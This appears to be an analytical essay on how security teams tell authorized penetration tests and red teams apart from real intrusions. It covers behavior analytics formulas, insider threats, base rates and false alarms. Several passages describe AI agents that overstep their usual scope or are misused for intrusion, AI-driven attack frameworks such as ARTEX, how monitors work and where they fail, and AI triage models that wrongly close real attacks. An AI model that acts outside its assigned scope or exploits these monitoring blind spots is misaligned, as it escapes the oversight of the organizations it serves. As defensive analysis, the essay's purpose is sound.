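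Testers and intruders both use the program ARTEX. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), describes such frameworks as red-teaming software "being applied beyond its defensive purpose". The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies continued to spread. *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) relays The Hacker News's report of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Attackers do not run all of them. An analyst who recognizes ARTEX on her network can use that knowledge to help stop the attack, but she learns little about whether her employer is paying for it.

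Source addresses are better evidence, because an intruder can't usually send traffic from a testing firm's own machines. *Simulated vs. Real Malware* (Thapa, 2024) describes a case from January 2024 in which analysts at the security company Darktrace saw what looked like the same malicious program at several customers at once. It closely resembled Remcos, a program that gives an intruder full remote control of a Windows computer, and the analysts first judged it malicious. They then traced it to a company that sells simulated attacks, and the name of the computer supplying the files confirmed that the attack was simulated. Since the first judgment rested on behavior and was wrong, the case seems to be better evidence that behavior alone could not distinguish simulated attacks from real ones than for Thapa's conclusion that Darktrace's software can.

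Even a trusted address doesn't reliably show who is using a machine. Vectra AI's *Attackers Can Use Your Admin Tools to Spy, Spread, and Steal* (2018) describes a manufacturer whose security staff had approved a Nessus scanner so that its scans would not raise alarms. During an exercise, a red team secretly took over the scanner. Vectra's software detected that the machine was performing actions in an unfamiliar order and scanning address ranges that the security staff would not normally scan, and it flagged the scanner as commandeered by an unauthorized person. The scanner did have a new operator, but it was an authorized red team, and nothing in the scans could have revealed that. The account comes from the vendor and describes a success, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

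### Staying, taking and destroying

Some differences come from what people want out of a system, and these are harder for an intruder to hide. A tester needs proof that she could have taken the data. Smith and Chris describe the usual proof as screenshots and a small sample of documents. Taking more would add nothing to her report, and it would leave her firm responsible for a copy of its client's secrets. Intruders go after whole mailboxes, backup files, databases and records of what people type. An intruder who took only a small sample would look more like a tester, but he would have much less to sell.

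Like the revealing acts described earlier, data theft comes late in an attack. In Sophos' cases, data left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and only 1.9 hours before anyone detected the attack. Some clients also ask a red team to show that a large theft would succeed, sometimes using invented data, which can look the same as real data in a network log.

Testers work to a deadline that intruders may not have. Smith and Chris note that a tester's chances of success shrink as the deadline approaches, while an intruder's grow with time. They add that ordinary tests leave out long-term eavesdropping on a network or its users' keyboards. A foothold that has been active for a year is therefore very unlikely to belong to a penetration test, unless somebody forgot to remove it. A foothold's age can eventually help identify a patient spy, but not an extortionist who expects to finish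 within days. Red teams also hide their footholds, though for weeks rather than years.

Cleanup is weaker evidence. Testers normally remove the programs and accounts they have added because the client must keep using the system, while intruders may erase records of their activity. Either kind of cleanup can leave files missing. Missing logs are also a poor sign of an intruder. They were the second most common problem in Sophos' miscellaneous findings, but the leading cause was that the logs were unavailable. Some firewalls kept them for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours.

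Disabled security software is also ambiguous. Some of Happe and Cito's interviewees defended having the client turn off antivirus before a test, because evading it "takes time not skill", while intruders turn it off themselves. Knowing which account disabled it and from where helps tell the two cases apart, but an intruder with administrator rights can do it from the same console the client would use.

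Real destruction remains the strongest sign of an attacker, for the reasons given earlier, but some authorized tests imitate it convincingly. Companies use breach and attack simulation products, which automatically run harmless versions of known attacks to check whether defenses respond. MalcomVetter (2026) explains in *How Wirespeed Eliminates Guesswork in Detecting Attack Simulations* that such a product may rename large numbers of files, as ransomware does, without encrypting anything that matters. A monitor that counts renamed files could mistake this for ransomware. Checking later whether the files still open would reveal the difference, but if they had been encrypted, it would be too late to protect them.

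### What a "probable test" label means

Some commercial detectors label the pattern that Lewis described. Secureworks, which Sophos bought in 2025, documents one in *Penetration Test*. The detector reads alerts from other detectors rather than looking at the network directly. It counts the alerts that suggest a penetration test, and when the count reaches a threshold within a set period, it produces a new alert with "Potential Pentest" in the title.

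Palo Alto Networks' *Penetration testing tool activity attempt* describes an alert that appears when a known testing tool sends a command to an online service such as Office 365. The alert's severity is informational if the command fails and medium if it succeeds. The only investigative step the document lists is to check whether a test is under way.

Neither label establishes that a test is taking place. The first means that many suspicious things happened close together, and the second means that somebody used a program associated with testers. The Secureworks title includes the important qualifier "Potential", but a tired analyst may stop noticing it after the tenth harmless case.

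The meaning of the first label is also shifting. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises defenders to watch for "high-volume bursts of activity" as a sign of AI-driven intrusions. The Secureworks detector counts roughly the same pattern, a burst of alerts, as a sign of a test.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are four tests for every intrusion, and that 90% of tests but only 20% of intrusions produce a burst of alerts. Ignoring other causes, the odds that a burst comes from a test are 3.6 to 0.2, a probability of 95%. If AI frameworks raise the share of intrusions that produce a burst to 80%, the odds fall to 3.6 to 0.8, or 82%. If intrusions also become twice as common, the probability falls to 69%. Almost a third of the bursts labeled as probable tests would then come from intrusions,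 even though neither the detector's rule nor the testers' behavior had changed.

Rapid7 (2021), another security company, proposed splitting such labels into two parts. One records whether an alert found something malicious, and the other records the context, including whether a red team was responsible. A detector could then report a burst of attack-like activity and leave the context field empty until someone filled it in.

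MalcomVetter, whose employer sells a monitoring service called Wirespeed, writes that an analyst who sees an obvious simulation can either escalate it and add to the noise, or assume it is a test and risk missing a real attacker. Simulations are usually much noisier than real attacks, he says, and an analyst will mostly recognize them. But intruders have used testers' tools and have hidden among red teams working on the same network, so Wirespeed used to treat every simulation as a real attack. It now connects to the customer's own simulation product (so far only SafeBreach) and closes a case only when that product's records show that it ran the attack. In the published example, this took 1.8 seconds.

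People working by hand do the same things as automated tools, but more slowly. Eye Security's *STORIES FROM THE SOC* (2025) describes someone manually working through a customer's network on a Monday afternoon and trying to extract stored Windows passwords. The activity showed "all signs of a serious attack". The analysts phoned the customer before isolating any machines and learned that it was a scheduled test.

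### Tests designed to look like a particular enemy

Many of the differences described so far come from quick, cheap tests. Red Canary, a security company, compares an intrusion to a bank robbery, in which the robber has to study the building, disable the cameras, open the vault and get away. It observes that tests often concentrate on showing that access is possible or on trying particular techniques. A trace that stops as soon as someone gains access to the target would suggest such a limited test.

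European financial regulators have set out to remove that difference. The European Central Bank introduced TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common framework for testing banks against the methods of real attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires similar tests, called threat-led penetration tests, for financial firms that their supervisors select. These firms must normally run one at least every three years.

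A threat-led test of a bank starts with research into which groups would plausibly attack it and how they work. The red team turns the findings into scenarios and carries them out on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks, so the red team has time to work slowly.

Each of these choices removes a clue that a monitor might have used. With twelve weeks to work, the red team doesn't face the deadline that made Lewis' testers noisy. It uses the research to copy a real group's habits instead of following a standard checklist, and secrecy keeps the defenders from identifying the test by its scheduled dates. Even without such rules, Happe and Cito's red-teamers said they study how a company works so their attacks "mirror expected traffic and behavior patterns". A detector trained on ordinary penetration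 tests would probably perform worst here, and it could easily label a hurried extortionist as a tester and a patient red team as a spy.

A red team still differs from a real attacker in some ways. It is not supposed to cause lasting damage, and the control team can stop the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team may also give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that the remaining weeks aren't wasted. An account in the trace that suddenly starts working for someone who had failed to break into it could be a sign of a leg-up, but it could equally mean that an employee sold the password. The clearest difference is that a real attacker would finish by emptying the accounts or encrypting the servers, whereas the red team finishes by writing a report.

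### Intruders who work like administrators

Red teams copy intruders and intruders copy administrators, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. Intruders copy administrators by "living off the land", which means using tools already installed for administration. This lets them avoid bringing in a suspicious program, and their commands are mixed in with thousands of similar ones.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, is the best-known example. Microsoft and several governments exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. The group logged on with valid accounts, explored the network with ordinary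 Windows commands, and sent its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers so that the source addresses would not stand out.

Windows includes a program called ntdsutil, which administrators use to maintain the database that holds every account on a network. They can also use it to copy the database when setting up a new server to manage logons. Volt Typhoon used it to make the same copy, so that it could take the copy away and work on the passwords. The command can be identical in the two cases, and the difference may lie in what happens next. A new server usually appears on the network after an administrator makes the copy, whereas an intruder packs the file and moves it. If defenders wait to see which happens, they put every password in the company at risk.

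In guidance published alongside the 2024 report, the American agencies and their foreign partners recommend that organizations record much more detail than the default settings do, store the logs where an intruder can't alter them, and learn what normal administration looks like on their own network. They acknowledge that defenders have trouble telling malicious use of these tools from legitimate use.

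Ordinary criminals depend on the same overlap. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to stolen or guessed credentials and other identity failures, so most of these intruders began by logging on. In 66% of cases, the intruder moved around inside the network with Remote Desktop, the standard Windows program for operating another computer. AnyDesk, which many helpdesks use, was the most abused remote-access product, and WinRAR was the most abused archiving program. The most misused Microsoft programs were almost the same as the year before, which suggests that defenders had not made them much harder to misuse.

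These shares show how often intruders use Remote Desktop, not how often a Remote Desktop session belongs to an intruder. Suppose a company has 5,000 Remote Desktop sessions a month, and once a year an intruder adds five more. If every session triggered an alert, about one alert in 12,000 would be correct. Sophos' data contain only intrusions, so data on ordinary Remote Desktop use would have to come from companies without intrusions.

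Companies can, however, make intrusion easier to tell from administration by changing what is normal. Impacket needs the programming language Python, which most office workers never use. Sophos therefore advises companies to block Python on machines that don't need it, and to consider opening a ticket to check suspicious use on the rest. Once Python is blocked in the sales department and administrators no longer use it there, its appearance is strong evidence that something is wrong. An intruder can switch to another tool, such as PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, which is much harder for a company to do without.

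### Automation

Much administration is now automated. Configuration management programs log on to every server and correct its settings. A deployment pipeline takes new code from programmers, tests it and installs it. These programs usually act through service accounts, which belong to software rather than to an employee and often have wide powers. They look alarming when judged by the features that might separate testers from intruders.

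| Feature | What a legitimate job may do | What may set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Change hundreds of servers in a few minutes | A programmer approved a change just before |
| Hours | Start at 2am | It starts at 2am every night |
| Breadth | Log on to every machine | The list of machines changes slowly |
| Credentials | Read stored passwords and keys | It reads the same ones each time |
| Data | Copy whole databases to an outside address | The address stays the same for months |
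| Cleanup | Delete temporary accounts and old logs | It deletes them on a schedule |

Most of the entries in the last column reflect regularity. A backup job repeats the same actions, unlike a person exploring a network for the first time. This probably makes automation easier to distinguish from intruders than human administrators are, as long as nothing unusual happens. But a server failure or a change of supplier can disrupt the usual pattern. The first backup to a new provider resembles data theft because it sends a large amount of sensitive data to an address the network has never contacted before.

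The exceptions defenders make for regular jobs are a greater difficulty. Vectra AI gives the example of Microsoft's software distribution system, which installs programs on many machines at once and leaves records that look like an intruder running commands remotely. Security products filter these records out because analysts would otherwise have too many to review. If an intruder takes over the distribution system, the filter also removes the records of the intruder's commands.

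Smith and Chris describe one such attack they knew of. An organization had written its own software distribution program and installed it on every computer, where it ran with domain administrator privileges. The program's password changed every few minutes. The attackers studied a copy of the program and found that it briefly held the password in memory as plain text. They automated reading it from there and gained control of the whole organization. Logons from that account would have looked routine because the program ran on every computer.

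Attackers also target the companies that make administrative software. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed a 2026 attack on ConnectWise to Chinese state hackers who used ARTEX. ConnectWise's products let IT firms manage their customers' computers. An intruder who compromises such a supplier can enter the customers' networks through a channel that their monitoring tools already treat as legitimate.

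AI agents have made it harder to tell these groups apart, because they have the speed and permissions of an automated job but not its regularity. A coding agent repairing a failed deployment may search the file system, open a file of access keys, try several commands that fail, and connect to a server it has never used. It may do in two minutes what might take a programmer an afternoon. An alert from a detector that looks for bursts of failed commands and credential reads would be justified.

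In November 2026 Darktrace gave the example of an agent that normally reads customer records during American business hours, then suddenly starts listing the contents of the company's document store and opening unusual external connections. Each step may use valid access and approved tools, so a permissions check could pass every one. Darktrace, which sells behavior monitors, argues that a monitor that tracks the agent's usual behavior would catch the change. It might well, but it would also raise the same alert if the agent's owner had given it a new assignment.

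Intrusions by AI agents can look like routine automation. Darktrace investigated several cases that it linked to ARTEX, and in most of the clearer ones it found network scanning, hidden connections or data being sent to outside addresses. In one case, in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, it saw no link to an outside controller. It saw only someone listing access keys and using application identities, which deployment pipelines also do.

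## Unusual behavior, insiders and false alarms

Darktrace suggests catching a misused AI agent by comparing its current behavior with its past behavior, a form of user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). UEBA scores how far an account or machine departs from its past behavior or that of its peers. It needs no list of known attacks, so it can catch an intruder whose methods are new. But it measures how unusual an action is, and people do unusual things at work for many innocent reasons.

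### How a behavior score works

Vendors seldom publish their formulas, but *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete method developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The software first builds a baseline of normal activity for each account from the past 14 days. It counts the services used, the network addresses and devices behind the logons, and the kinds of request, and it records the share of logons that succeeded. Groups of people with similar jobs get baselines too, since an administrator normally uses more services than an accountant.

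The software then compares each account with its peers:

peer score = (account's value − peers' median) ÷ (1.4826 × peers' typical deviation)

The typical deviation is the median distance between the peers' values and the median of those values. Using medians keeps one unusual peer from distorting the result. The number 1.4826 makes the score roughly comparable to a count of standard deviations.

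Suppose seven administrators used 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 services in the past two weeks. Their median is 5. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the typical deviation is 1. An eighth administrator used 14 services, so her score is (14 − 5) ÷ 1.4826, or about 6.1. If she had used 7, her score would have been about 1.3.

Her own history gives a second kind of score, based on how often she has done something before:

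rarity score = −ln((times seen + 1) ÷ (all logons + possible values))

If none of her 200 logons fell between 2am and 3am, a logon in that hour scores −ln(1 ÷ 224), or 5.4. The 224 is her 200 logons plus one for each of the 24 hours in a day. If 60 of the 200 fell between 9am and 10am, a logon in that hour scores 1.3.

The next step is to combine the scores. Ghantasala and colleagues use an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one event from the rest. Unusual events separate quickly. A simpler rule, which a person can work by hand, comes from Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Each warning sign has a weight between 0 and 1 and raises the account's risk as follows:

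new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Suppose the administrator's 14 services carry a weight of 0.5, the hour 0.3, and a device she has never used before 0.4. Her risk rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.65, and then to 0.79. Canale's system raises an alert at 0.7 when at least two signs agree, so the third sign would trigger an alert to an analyst. Risk also halves every six hours, so if the signs had appeared twelve hours apart, her risk would have peaked at 0.5 without triggering an alert.

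The last step is to set a threshold. Ghantasala and colleagues base it on how many alerts the team can review. A team that monitors 50,000 events a day and has time to review 20 alerts would flag the most unusual 0.04%. It would get about 20 alerts on a typical day whether or not there was an intruder. An alert therefore means that an event was among the most unusual of the day, but on a quiet day even those events may not be very unusual.

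Commercial products work similarly. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes how its Sentinel monitoring system compares each activity with the user's own history, the user's peers and the whole organization. Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share with the user, giving more weight to small groups. It then scores each activity from 0 to 10.

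### Rarity, authorization and harm

A UEBA score measures how rare an action is, not whether the owner consented to it or whether it does harm. Rarity, consent and harm can occur in almost any combination.

| Case | Rare? | Authorized? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new administrator's first week | Yes | Yes | No |
| A yearly penetration test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A tester opens an excluded payroll database | Yes | No | Probably not |
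| A routine, approved cleanup deletes the wrong files | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee sells customer files she reads every day | Reading them is routine | She may read them but not sell them | Yes |

The new administrator has no history, so everything he does is new. Ghantasala and colleagues deal with this by including other administrators' behavior in his baseline. With one possible setting, his baseline after ten logons would be one-sixth his own behavior and five-sixths theirs. The software also holds back its "never seen before" signals until he has built up some history. This spares him a week of false suspicion, but it would also spare an intruder using a newly created account.

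The new administrator stops looking unusual after a few weeks, but a yearly penetration test looks unusual each time. The longest baseline period that Microsoft lists for Sentinel is 180 days, so the baseline no longer includes last year's test when the next one begins. A longer baseline would make the test look familiar, but an intruder who took the same steps would then look familiar too.

Correctly identifying a test can cause a similar problem. The method of Ghantasala and colleagues keeps flagged events out of the baseline until someone reviews them, then adds back those that an expert confirms as benign. The tester's scans would then count as normal behavior for the next two weeks. A company could avoid this by marking the scans as authorized but keeping them out of the baseline.

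The employee who sells files, by contrast, keeps a low score because she opens the same customer records at the same time of day as she did last month. Microsoft's scale runs from 0 ("benign") to 10 ("highly anomalous"), which mixes harm with rarity. Her thefts could therefore score close to "benign" because they are routine.

Microsoft warns that an anomaly is not necessarily malicious or even suspicious. Its *Tutorial* gives the example of a user who appears to log on from New York and London within the same hour. The user may have been using a VPN, which routes traffic through another location. It would be just as useful to warn that normal behavior is not necessarily harmless.

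Rarity can still be good evidence for distinguishing an administrator from an intruder using the administrator's account, because the intruder doesn't know the administrator's habits and will probably break some of them. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing an intruder from a tester. Both are new to the network, may be using someone else's account, and are looking for things the account's usual owner already knows how to find. A high anomaly score is about equally likely in either case, so it hardly changes the odds.

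### Insiders

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them (quoted in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, 2025). This covers nearly everyone who has ever worked at a company. The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects cases of insider crime, defines a malicious insider more narrowly, as someone who intentionally exceeds or misuses authorized access in a way that harms the organization's information or systems (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, 2011).

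Misusing access is harder to detect than exceeding it. An engineer who opens another department's files may leave a record of a refused or unusual request. If she misuses her access instead, she opens files she is supposed to open, using her own valid logon, and only her purpose or what she later does with the files is wrong.

This makes insiders the hardest case for behavioral detection. When someone steals an account, the thief's habits may differ from the owner's, but a dishonest employee keeps her usual habits. Fraud can look even more ordinary than file theft. In a summary of 116 insider cases, 44 of them frauds, Carnegie Mellon University (2006) described the typical fraudster as a current employee in a non-technical job. Such people used their own passwords and only legitimate commands, and they worked from the office during working hours.

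Hanley and colleagues found much the same in 50 thefts of intellectual property, such as designs and source code. Almost half took place during normal business hours and 20% outside them, while the timing of the rest was mostly unknown. The insider was on site in 62% of cases. By contrast, Sophos found that 78.9% of data thefts by intruders took place outside business hours. A rule that treats daytime copying as less suspicious would therefore help find outsiders but make insiders harder to find.

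The most useful clue in these cases often comes from outside the trace. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a chapter from a book based on the same database, reports that most insiders who steal intellectual property do so as they are leaving, usually to use it in a new job or their own business. Very few plan to sell it. A company that knows who has resigned can watch those people's email and removable drives more closely. In one case, an employer noticed that a researcher had downloaded many confidential documents before he left, and police arrested him before he could move them to his new employer's network.

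That researcher's downloads were unusual, and a UEBA system might well have caught him. The same may be true of many hurried thefts. But somebody who takes a few documents a week, or who remembers what she reads, shows a monitor much less unusual behavior. A company can ban sending customer files to personal email, so that a program can check for the action without having to judge its purpose. The ban will catch the thief, but also the employee who wanted to finish her work at home.

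The evidence on insiders also has a large gap, because the database includes only people who were caught and whose cases became public. In a survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, organizations said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. The book chapter found no system administrator who had stolen intellectual property, but it notes that some may be doing so without being caught. Even convictions can't show how many other thieves looked normal enough to escape notice.

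Some detectors could make this worse by allowing trusted people more unusual behavior. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes one that adjusts each person's threshold by trust, so someone with a good record needs a higher score to set off an alert. This should reduce false alarms about reliable staff, but it also makes the detector least sensitive to a long-serving employee who has just decided to steal.

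### The base-rate argument

Even a detector that recognizes most intrusions can produce mostly false alarms, because intrusions are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explains this with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the sick.

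The base rate is the share of all cases that are real intrusions, whether or not they trigger an alert. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving about ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two in three alerts would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be correct.

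The detection rate affects the share of correct alerts much less than the false-alarm rate does. If the detector with the lower false-alarm rate caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson therefore concluded that the limiting factor was how well a detector suppresses false alarms. The anomaly detectors whose results he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his example required.

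He had no measurements of how often intrusions happen and said his starting figures were assumptions. He also conceded that his example suits quick attacks better than a long impersonation, which gives a detector many more records to judge. He did not think he had proved anomaly detection hopeless, and wrote that showing it could never meet the standard would take as much work as showing it could.

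Axelsson divided activity into two groups, intrusive and harmless. Authorized tests are a third group, and including them changes the result. Suppose a firm sees 10,000 sessions a year that use intrusion-like tools, and its detector flags 95% of tests and intrusions but only 1% of administrative sessions.

| Kind of session | Sessions a year | Share flagged | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 9,970 | 1% | 99.7 |
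| Authorized tests | 28 | 95% | 26.6 |
| Intrusions | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 128.2 |

Precision, the share of alerts that are real intrusions, is 1.9 out of 128.2 here, or 1.5%. Most of the other alerts come from administrative work, so the obvious remedy is to make the detector better at recognizing administrators.

If the firm never flagged an administrator again, the detector would still raise about 28.5 alerts a year, and its precision would be only 6.7% because it would still flag tests. That is the proportion of intrusions among all tests and intrusions, 2 in 30. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would not change the precision, since the detector would also flag more tests.

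Removing only the tests would help even less. If the firm could identify every authorized test from its records but still flagged 1% of administration, about 102 alerts would remain and precision would be 1.9%. The firm has to solve both problems for most alerts to be right. Better knowledge of how administrators behave can deal with the false alarms from administration, but telling tests from intrusions requires either a difference in behavior between testers and intruders or a record of who has permission.

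A precision of 1.5% can still be acceptable. In *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. At 15 minutes each, the firm's 128 alerts would take 32 hours a year, which is little time to spend on finding two intrusions. Low precision becomes a problem when the firm runs hundreds of such detectors, or when analysts who have seen sixty harmless alerts in a row give the next one thirty seconds.

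### What "99% false positives" means

The best-known figure on false alarms comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which did not set out to measure how common they are. The study relied mainly on interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centers (five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India). The researchers first surveyed 20 practitioners to decide what to ask. They found participants through senior contacts, not at random.

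The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a count, of the alarms his or her center generated. The analyst added that "we still have to look at them". Other participants gave very different numbers. One survey respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

Later work has sometimes left out this detail. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for reviewing alerts, cites the study as evidence that empirical research has found false-positive rates near 99%, then cites industry reports of 40% to 45%. Neither figure is a good estimate of a typical rate, because the first is an analyst's remark about a single workplace and the second comes from companies' surveys.

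Alahmadi and colleagues separate false alarms, where no security event took place, from benign triggers, which are correct detections of legitimate behavior. They conclude that most of the 99% that analysts called "false positives" were benign triggers. An incident responder told them that benign triggers were very common in practice because legitimate activity can look exactly like particular malware.

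One interviewee's customer sold drop-leaf tables, or something similar. Whenever somebody bought a "drop table", the sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. This was a false alarm in the strict sense, since nobody had sent a database command. Another common alert correctly reported old, vulnerable versions of Java, but it was a benign trigger because many companies knew about them and kept them anyway.

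The two alarms need different remedies. An engineer can fix the table-seller's alarm with a better rule that checks whether the words are part of a command. Improving the Java rule won't help, because its alert about the software is already correct. The analyst doesn't know that the company has accepted the risk. An alert about an authorized penetration test is like the Java alert, since a more accurate detector would only report the test more reliably.

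Often someone has that knowledge but hasn't told the analyst. One team saw a flood of ping messages and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know the cause. It was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling them. Commercial monitoring firms face a greater obstacle because they know only what their customers choose to share. Some interviewees said that analysts at these firms feel pressure to report everything suspicious to the customer to avoid looking incompetent or risking a fine.

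Yang and colleagues later found that benign triggers made up 49% of one center's alerts, which supports the distinction but not the 99% figure. The center also recorded many failed attacks, which are neither false alarms nor benign. Counting them as false positives because they did no harm would make a detector look worse for detecting real attackers.

When harmless activity triggers a rule, companies often add an exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes this from triage, the sorting of alerts after they arrive. Triage affects one alert, while an exception permanently narrows the rule, and exceptions accumulate. If a team excludes a testing firm's favorite program after each year's test, the rule will also fail to detect that program in the months when nobody is authorized to use it.

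### Why anomaly detection is harder than it looks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors while companies used so few. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions, and that ordinary network traffic varies so much that exceptions are common. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can ruin a company.

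Sommer and Paxson called another difficulty the semantic gap. A detector flags an event as unusual, but the analyst needs to know what the event means and what to do about it. Nobody can tell from the administrator's peer score of 6.1 whether she has a new project, has lent someone her password or is preparing to sell the company's data. They advised researchers to define a narrow threat and to understand exactly what their detector had learned, but did not conclude that machine learning was useless here.

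Ghantasala and colleagues tried to close part of the gap. In their design, experts write rules that sort the unusual events into named threats, such as password guessing, and a second model learns from the sorted examples. This gives the analyst a more useful alert, but the categories describe kinds of attack and misconfiguration, so an authorized tester who guesses passwords would correctly be labeled "brute force".

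Their own test shows why a sensible design isn't enough. On real logon records containing red-team activity, their detector scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while two simple baselines scored 0.76. They didn't claim that their method detects attacks better than existing ones. The test used a reduced version of the design on one public dataset, so a bank with richer records might do better. The result is still useful to weigh against vendors' claims, especially since the authors had reason to hope for a better one.

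In March 2026 Microsoft discontinued two of its own anomaly detections in Sentinel because of low-quality results, even though they had the narrow, well-defined target that Sommer and Paxson recommended, which in this case was computer-generated website names. The detections were not part of Sentinel's UEBA system, so their removal is only weak evidence about UEBA.

### How many alerts analysts receive

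Published figures on alert volume vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of using AI in security operations, puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of analysts received fewer than 5,000 a day, while some at large organizations received more than 100,000.

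Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Software may discard or merge thousands of raw alerts before a person sees any. At 15 minutes each, 100 serious alerts would take 25 hours, or a full working day for three analysts. A center with 100,000 alerts a day must therefore be ignoring nearly all of them or leaving them to software.

*SherAgent* examined 596 randomly chosen alerts from one operation and found that over half had no precedent there. For those alerts, analysts could not look up how a colleague had settled an earlier case, which limits how much experience helps. The finding also suggests that novelty is a weak warning sign by itself, because it is so common.

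### Using behavior to rank alerts

The case for UEBA is stronger when analysts use it to decide what to investigate first. The software then only has to rank intrusions higher, on average, than harmless events, without determining whether any particular event is an attack. Analysts can work as far down the list as time allows.

Canale tested this with a simulated company modeled on Google's published infrastructure, and allowed each system ten false alarms a day. Simple rules that matched known attack patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms, they found 1%. A system that combined weak signals about each account and gave more weight to the rarer ones found 49% with a limit of ten.

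Linking related accounts and machines improved detection further. A stolen session on a laptop, an odd logon to a server and an unusual database query may each look minor, but together they can put one person at the top of the list. For attacks that left evidence in several kinds of system, linking them raised the share found from 62% to 81% with the same signals and budget. Some large data thefts still went undetected until Canale added a baseline for each account, database table and hour, which is ordinary UEBA.

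The simulation made detection easier by logging everything and providing tables that reliably connected people with their devices and accounts. On a real set of logon records without those tables, the systems found red-team activity within the false-alarm budget only once. Even in the simulation, the share of attacks found fell by half when the company became ten times larger and the budget stayed at ten false alarms.

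Products use the same idea. Sentinel can add true-or-false fields to a record, such as whether a user has connected from a country before, and Microsoft recommends combining several of them in an investigation. Microsoft has also described a priority score for each user that takes into account security alerts, abnormal activity and the damage the account could do. Potential damage has nothing to do with how rare the behavior is, but it is sensible to check an account that controls the whole network before one with little access.

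In the firm with 128 alerts, a perfect ranking of attack-like behavior would put about 28 or 29 tests and intrusions at the top and the administrators below them. It could not put the two intrusions above the tests unless their behavior differed. But it would leave only about 29 sessions to check, and an analyst can make that many phone calls in a year to ask whether each one was part of a test.

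### Letting AI close alerts

AI models can read an alert, gather the related records and judge whether it needs attention, which could relieve analysts of most harmless cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on this work by giving them recorded network traffic and asking whether an alert was a true or false positive.

However, that task is easier than the one an analyst faces. The researchers labeled an alert true if it matched only malicious traffic and false if it matched harmless traffic, so attack traffic from an authorized test would have counted as malicious. A model could therefore score 100% without distinguishing authorized attacks from unauthorized ones.

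In Canale's figures, the model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. If it did the same with the firm's 128 alerts and, because tests resemble attacks, closed tests at the same rate as intrusions, about 26 to 30 alerts would remain. Precision would rise from 1.5% to a little over 4%, but the expected number of intrusions reaching an analyst would fall from 1.9 to between 1.1 and 1.3. Letting the model close alerts would not be worthwhile, because the firm would save only about 25 hours a year and miss roughly a third or more of the intrusions that would otherwise reach an analyst.

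Limiting the model's authority worked better. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 could close only some of the others. About 80% of the detected attacks reached a person whatever the model decided. Over three simulated periods, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to close. Over three new periods, the system found 57% of attacks and the model wrongly closed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

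One of the simulated attacks resembles the problem of authorization. An employee uses an emergency privilege that is allowed only during an incident, when no incident is under way. The harmless activity in the simulation includes real incident response, so the same privilege can appear there legitimately. A monitor can check whether there was an incident only if somebody keeps a list of them.

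## Detection data in which the attacker was an authorized tester

Researchers usually score intrusion detectors on recorded activity with the attacks labeled. Companies seldom publish logs of real break-ins, so the attacks in the best-known public data come from red teams or simulations. The network owners had authorized the red teams' attacks, but researchers still count it as a correct detection when a detector flags them.

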